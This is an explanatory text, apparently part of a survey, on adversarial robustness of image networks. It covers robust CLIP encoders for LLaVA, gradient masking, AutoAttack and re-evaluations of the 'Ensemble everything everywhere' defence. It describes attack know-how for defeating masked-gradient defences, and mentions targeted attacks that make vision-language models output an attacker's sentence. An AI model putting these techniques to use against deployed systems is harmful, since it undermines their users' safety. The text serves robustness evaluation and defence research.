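The inner search looks for the perturbation that moves the new embedding farthest from the original embedding of the clean image, and training then reduces that distance. Unlike the copying attack of Sabour and colleagues, which moves the representation towards a guide, this search moves it away from the original embedding. The training requires no labels or captions. Because δ = 0 is among the allowed perturbations, the objective also keeps the embeddings of clean images close to the original ones.

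That second property matters for systems that reuse the encoder. A vision-language model such as LLaVA passes the encoder's output to a language model trained on the original embeddings. If fine-tuning moved those embeddings, the language model would need retraining. If the new embedding of every perturbed image stays within a distance r of the original encoder's embedding of the clean image, the output of a later component with Lipschitz constant K can change by at most Kr. A caption score can change by at most r if the caption's embedding has length 1.

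Vision-language models need protection from small input changes. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, attacked LLaVA-1.5 and Llama 3.2 Vision with untargeted PGD, and both models answered questions about the altered images less accurately. Llama 3.2 Vision was less accurate on clean images, but its accuracy fell less under attack, particularly when the perturbations were larger. The two models differ in architecture and training, so the comparison doesn't show which difference made Llama 3.2 Vision more robust.

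Schlarmann and colleagues trained encoders with budgets of 2/255 and 4/255 and used them to replace the original CLIP encoder in LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, without retraining anything else. Attacks that had made the original systems produce a sentence of the attacker's choice then largely failed. Accuracy on clean images fell somewhat, and it fell more with the larger budget.

The success of this method shows that stabilising the representation is enough to protect very different later components. The training never uses a class boundary, so the sensitivity it removes must lie in the layers that produce the representation, and not only in how a final layer divides it. The loss of clean accuracy again fits the second explanation, if some of the original embedding came from faint patterns. If the third explanation is right, the regions that CLIP assigns to a caption, which filled almost all of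 pixel space in the original encoder, should have far fewer dimensions in the fine-tuned one. Researchers could test this prediction.

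## How to tell whether a network has become robust

Researchers usually judge a defence by attacking the defended network. If the attack fails, the network may be robust, or the attack may have missed an input that causes an error. A small measured shift in the representation is also ambiguous, because the largest shift an attack finds is only a lower bound on the largest possible shift. Similarly, accuracy under attack is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy.

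### Flat at the image, steep nearby

Suppose that a network's margin on some image depends on a change t to one pixel value:

m(t) = 2 − 400 · ReLU(t − 0.01) + 400 · ReLU(t − 0.02).

At the image, t is 0 and both ReLU units are inactive, so the margin is 2 and its gradient is zero. The margin stays at 2 until t reaches 0.01, then falls to zero at 0.015 and to −2 at 0.02. The network therefore misclassifies the image under some perturbations smaller than half the usual budget of 0.031. But FGSM and PGD move each pixel by the sign of its gradient, and the sign of zero is zero, so an attack that starts at the image never changes it. A gradient penalty at this image would also be zero.

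This is gradient masking, in which errors lie nearby but the gradient gives an attacker no useful direction towards them. In this example, an attacker could find the slope by trying a few random starting points. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) describes a function that hides the slope almost everywhere. It rounds every pixel value up to the next multiple of 1/255 and passes the result to an ordinary network. Stored images contain only such multiples, so rounding doesn't change the network's outputs for them. Between multiples, the output is constant, so the gradient is zero.

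An attacker can ignore the rounding and compute FGSM on the ordinary network. With a budget of 8/255, FGSM moves each value of a stored image by eight whole steps, so the rounding doesn't change the altered image either. The network with rounding therefore makes the same mistakes on these images as the ordinary network.

Goodfellow was criticizing CLEVER, a score that samples gradients at random points around an image to estimate how large a perturbation a network can withstand. With the rounding in place, every sampled gradient would be zero and the network would look extremely robust. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replies that CLEVER uses the scores before softmax, so saturated probabilities can't shrink the gradients it samples, and that many random samples will probably fall outside a small region where gradients are masked. The paper accepts that rounding remains a problem.

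High confidence can also mask gradients, as it did in the two-pixel network. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes a published CIFAR-10 defence with this problem. The defence produced such large scores that almost every entry of the cross-entropy gradient came out as zero in floating-point arithmetic, and PGD was almost completely ineffective. Dividing all the scores by a constant made the same attack far more effective, even though it changes no prediction.

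### Signs that an attack has failed

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at a 2018 machine-learning conference. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. Some of the seven used operations without a useful derivative, such as rounding. Others added randomness, so that the gradient changed each time it was computed, or ran such long chains of computation that the gradient vanished or exploded.

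Attackers can work around each of these. For rounding, they can keep it when computing the output but treat it as having no effect when computing the gradient. For randomness, they can average gradients over many random draws. For long chains, they can rewrite the problem in other variables to avoid differentiating through the chain.

Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masked gradients:

- One-step attacks succeed more often than many-step attacks. A longer search should do at least as well, so it has probably become stuck.
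- Attacks that don't use gradients succeed more often than attacks that do.
- A much larger budget hardly raises the success rate.
- Some images survive even an unlimited budget. Without a limit, an attacker could replace the whole picture, so accuracy should fall to zero.
- Random sampling, with 100,000 points or more, finds errors that the gradient search missed.

These signs may not reveal every case of gradient masking, which can also arise by accident. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022), which treats masking as a matter of degree, cites a finding that adversarial training with one-step attacks can make a network's loss so nonlinear that a single step no longer finds a damaging change to the input.

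### What a standard attack suite adds

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack so that every defence would face the same four attacks, with no settings to adjust. Two of them are versions of PGD that start with a step of twice the budget and halve it when progress stalls. One of these follows the cross-entropy loss. The other follows a ratio of gaps between scores:

−(score of the correct class − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score).

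For scores of 5 for dog, 3 for cat and 0 for ship, with dog correct, the ratio is −2/5, or −0.4. Multiplying the scores by ten leaves it at −0.4, but the probability of "cat" drops from 12% to about two in a billion, and the cross-entropy gradient almost disappears with it. (AutoAttack uses a variant of the ratio that aims at nine wrong classes in turn.)

The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and uses only the network's output scores, not its gradients. AutoAttack counts an image as misclassified if any of the four attacks succeeds.

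The table gives results for four CIFAR-10 networks at a perturbation budget of about 8/255. The first three use defences from Atzmon et al., Xiao et al. and Pang et al., and the fourth is the adversarially trained network from Mądry et al.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, score ratio | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atzmon | 81.3% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% |
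| Xiao | 79.3% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |
| Pang | 93.5% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |
| Mądry | 87.1% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |

Each of the first three networks withstood one attack almost completely but did much worse under another. On Xiao's network, random search beat the best gradient-based attack by about 12 points, which is one of the warning signs. On the adversarially trained network, the three gradient-based attacks gave nearly the same figure and random search was less effective, as expected if the gradients are informative. A small lead for random search proves little, because on MNIST it beat the gradient-based attacks by two points even on the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues.

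Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks without random components. For all but one, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight of those.

Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimal test and don't claim that it finds every error. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), RobustBench lists each network's accuracy under AutoAttack alongside the best known estimate, since a later attack may lower the figure. Only a certificate gives a lower bound on the true robust accuracy. For one MNIST network that Croce and Hein tested at a perturbation budget of 0.3, accuracy under AutoAttack was 94.0% and a certificate guaranteed 93.3%, so the true figure must lie between the two. For most networks, the gap is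 much wider or no certificate exists.

### Following an attack step by step

PGD produces a series of altered images, and how a network responds across the series might reveal more than its final accuracy. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, August 2026) tested this on Fashion-MNIST. It compared three copies of a small network with two convolutional layers, one with standard training and two with adversarial training at budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. It measured robust accuracy with 20-step PGD, using three random starts.

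| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD at 0.1 | PGD at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| Adversarial, 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

Durgule recorded the loss, gradient and predicted label at every step from a single random start, for 3,000 correctly classified images per network. The average losses of the two adversarially trained networks rose along similar curves to 0.388 and 0.440. Their robust accuracies differ by 60 points, so Durgule concludes that the loss curve doesn't reliably indicate robustness.

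That comparison mixes two budgets. The loss curves come from attacks at 0.1, where the networks' accuracies differ by only 2.3 points, while the 60-point difference appears at 0.2. Networks that are about equally robust at 0.1 should have similar loss curves there. The result supports the narrower conclusion that a network's behaviour at one budget may not predict its behaviour at a larger one.

The gradient directions are better evidence for Durgule's view. At the first step, the average cosine between successive gradients was 0.76 in the network trained at 0.1 and 0.20 in the one trained at 0.2, although the two were almost equally robust at that budget. So the steadiness of the gradient direction doesn't reliably indicate how robust a network is.

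Durgule found that the number of steps before the label changes distinguished the networks best. Most images failed at the first step in the standard network, while many survived all 20 in the network trained at 0.2. But surviving every step is nearly the same as counting towards robust accuracy, so the two measures were bound to agree. The table implies that about 85% and 89% of the initially correct images survive at 0.1 in the two adversarially trained networks, which is not a large difference. The study covered one simple dataset and one small design, and did not use AutoAttack.

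### Defences that combine layers

When an attack targets a network's final scores, the intermediate layers still largely indicate the true class. Fort and Lakshminarayanan suggested using this to flag images whose intermediate and final layers indicate different classes, or to classify images by a vote across layers. They built a defence based on voting, called "Ensemble everything everywhere".

The network receives four versions of each image, at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels per side, with random noise, shifts and changes of contrast and colour. A linear probe on each layer produces class scores, and a rule called CrossMax combines them. CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores. It then subtracts each class's highest adjusted score from all of that class's adjusted scores. Finally, for each class, it takes the median or a high-ranking score across layers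 instead of the average.

Suppose three layers give dog and cat scores of (3, 1), (4, 2) and (1, 9), because an attack has changed only the last layer's answer from dog to cat. Averaging gives 2.7 for dog and 4 for cat, so the attack succeeds. CrossMax turns the scores into (0, −2), (0, −2) and (−8, 0), with medians of 0 for dog and −2 for cat, so the last layer's high cat score no longer outweighs the other two layers.

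Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255, without adversarial training. With light adversarial training they reported 78% and 51%, both above the records at the time. The CIFAR-10 figures came from only 128 images, so each has a standard error of about 4 points. The perturbations that fooled their networks often looked like the target class, and Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed that a network whose perturbations look this way will also be robust.

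In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues trained the defence with its official code and found severe gradient masking. In one check, they replaced the final layer with one that guaranteed an error near every image. The original attack found that error for only 60% of the images, so it was too weak to test the defence.

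The randomness made the loss so jagged that gradients were unreliable. CrossMax made them even less useful because it takes a median for each class. The output then depends mainly on whichever layer ranks in the middle, so the gradient contains little information about the others. Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced CrossMax with a plain average while searching for perturbations, then tested the altered images on the full defence. The table shows the defence's remaining accuracy after each improvement to the attack.

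| Attack at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Searching with a plain average | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Averaging gradients over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more averaging and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

These are averages over ten runs on 100 images. Combining this attack with a second one lowered the figures slightly, to 10.9% and 13.6%.

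An earlier version of this re-evaluation, *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, reported only 4% on CIFAR-10, but that figure is wrong because the attack broke the 8/255 limit. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) showed that the attack ran in up to 20 rounds and that each round applied the limit to the change from the previous round's output instead of from the original image. The total change could therefore reach 160/255. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the mistake, and the figures in the table come from the corrected attack.

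Fort also ran attacks within the limit on a stronger version of the defence, which combined all 54 layers of a ResNet-152. In a preliminary test, its accuracy on CIFAR-100 stayed above 20%. This doesn't contradict the 14% reported by Zhang and colleagues, because they tested a different network. Both figures are far below the original 48%. The versions with adversarial training, which had the highest claimed accuracies, were not public, so Zhang and colleagues could not test them.

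Fort objects that some successful attacks change what people see. At a lecture, he showed the audience two attacked images and a short list of possible classes. Most people made the same mistakes as the network, calling a house a road and the sea a mountain. This is weak evidence because he used only two images and limited the possible answers, but Bartoldson and colleagues found the same effect in a larger test. Zhang and colleagues agree that some of their perturbations look meaningful, but others don't, so they conclude that meaningful-looking perturbations are not a trustworthy sign of robustness.

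Early layers that still represent the input accurately give little protection against an attacker whose search includes every layer, and the same is true of a detector that compares layers. The attacks also need checking. Zhang and colleagues now save the altered images and use a separate program to test them against the original defence.

### When the representation should move but doesn't

A network that gives every image the same representation has a Jacobian of zero, and no perturbation can shift its last layers, but it is useless. Real networks can have a milder form of this fault, in which the representation stays the same even when the image changes into something else.

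An ordinary adversarial example changes the network's answer although a person's would stay the same. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes these from invariance-based examples, in which the network wrongly keeps its answer after a change that would lead a person to give a different one.

To find images that look different but get the same class scores, Jacobsen and colleagues built an invertible network, which produces as many output numbers as there are pixel values and can be run backwards from any set of outputs to an image. On ImageNet, 1,000 of the outputs serve as class scores, and the rest don't affect the classification. The researchers combined the class scores of one image with the remaining outputs of another and ran the network backwards. The resulting picture looked like the second image but had exactly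 the same class scores as the first. The network was about as accurate as a ResNet-18, so a poor classifier doesn't explain the result. A gradient-based search produced the same kind of picture for an ordinary ResNet-152, with approximately matching scores.

The paper attributes this to the cross-entropy loss, which trains a network to extract enough evidence to predict the label but not to use any evidence beyond that. Its remedy adds a second classifier that tries to predict the class from the outputs the main network ignores when classifying. The main network is trained to make this second classifier fail, which moves evidence about the class into the scores.

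ReLU can easily cause some of this insensitivity. Li, Zhang and Malik (2019), in *Approximate Feature Collisions in Neural Nets*, point out that a ReLU unit outputs zero for any negative input. Different images can therefore produce the same activations, which they call a feature collision. In the two-pixel network, the image (0.5, 0) gives first-layer inputs of (1.5, −1), and the image (0.9, 0.6) gives (1.5, 0). ReLU turns both into (1.5, 0), so both images have the representation (1.5, 1.5). The network represents these images identically although they are 0.72 apart, yet it is so sensitive near (1, 1) that a perturbation of length 0.21 was enough to change its answer.

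Li and colleagues searched for collisions in trained networks. On MNIST, they started from a picture of another digit and found five images that people could see were not 7s, but whose first-layer activations nearly matched those of a 7. They then blended the five in 2,000 random proportions, and the network classified every blend as a 7 with practically 100% confidence. On ImageNet, they assembled pictures from patches of real photographs, starting from an image of a church. A VGG-16 network gave blends of these pictures an average 80% probability of being a cleaver. Because the collisions come from the activation function, Li and colleagues argue that more training data can't generally remove them.

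Large input changes can also leave a linear layer's output unchanged. *Contrasting Adversarial Perturbations* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) notes that a layer with n inputs and m outputs, where n is larger than m, has at least n − m independent directions along which input changes don't affect the output. A first layer that reduced 3,072 pixel values to 512 numbers would have at least 2,560 such directions. The table gives the typical change in a CIFAR-10 network's outputs for perturbations of a base size and 32 times that size.

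| Perturbation | Base size | 32 times the base size |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.12 | 5.0 |
| PGD | 6.2 | 11.3 |
| Ignored direction | less than 10⁻¹⁴ | less than 10⁻¹⁴ |

An attacker could make an adversarial perturbation much longer without changing its effect by adding a change in a direction that doesn't affect the network's output. A perturbation's length can therefore be a poor guide to how much of it reaches the later layers. Many networks avoid this weakness at the input because their first layer produces more numbers than it receives, but a later layer may still discard information.

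Training a network to resist small perturbations can make it less sensitive to changes that alter the true class. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that classifiers trained for robustness within an ℓ2 or similar limit were more vulnerable than undefended ones to invariance-based examples, in which the true class changes but the network's prediction doesn't. This was true even when the changes stayed within the limit. Robust accuracy can't reveal this fault because it is calculated as if no allowed perturbation changes the true class. When an attack turns a horse into something people no longer recognise as a horse, the answer "horse" still counts as correct.

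A robust network's representation should hardly move when an input change is irrelevant to the class, and move a long way when the class changes. Low sensitivity everywhere is therefore the wrong goal. A limit on the Jacobian alone restricts sensitivity to both kinds of change equally.

### What a sound report of robustness states

A robustness claim has to begin with a threat model, which specifies what the attacker knows, which changes are allowed and what counts as success. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide for researchers, asks for attacks adapted to the specific defence and says other attacks are necessary but not sufficient. In practice, that means running a standard suite of attacks and then designing one against whatever makes the new defence different, such as its randomness or its voting rule.

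The report should specify the budget's norm and give results at more than one size. Durgule's network kept 73% accuracy at the budget used in its training but only 8% at twice that budget. Accuracy should eventually fall to zero as the budget grows, so results at larger budgets also help check the attack. The report should state how many images the researchers attacked, and give clean accuracy next to that of a matched network with standard training, so that readers can see how much clean accuracy was lost in making the network robust.

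To test the last layers, researchers should measure how far the representation shifts under random noise and under an attack of the same length. The attack should maximize this shift, because one that targets the label may miss large shifts. If the attack moves the representation no farther than the noise does, it has probably failed to find the worst perturbation, which must move the representation at least as far as a random one. Researchers should also divide both shifts by the typical distance between the representations of images from different classes, so that a network doesn't appear more robust merely because all its representations have moved closer together.
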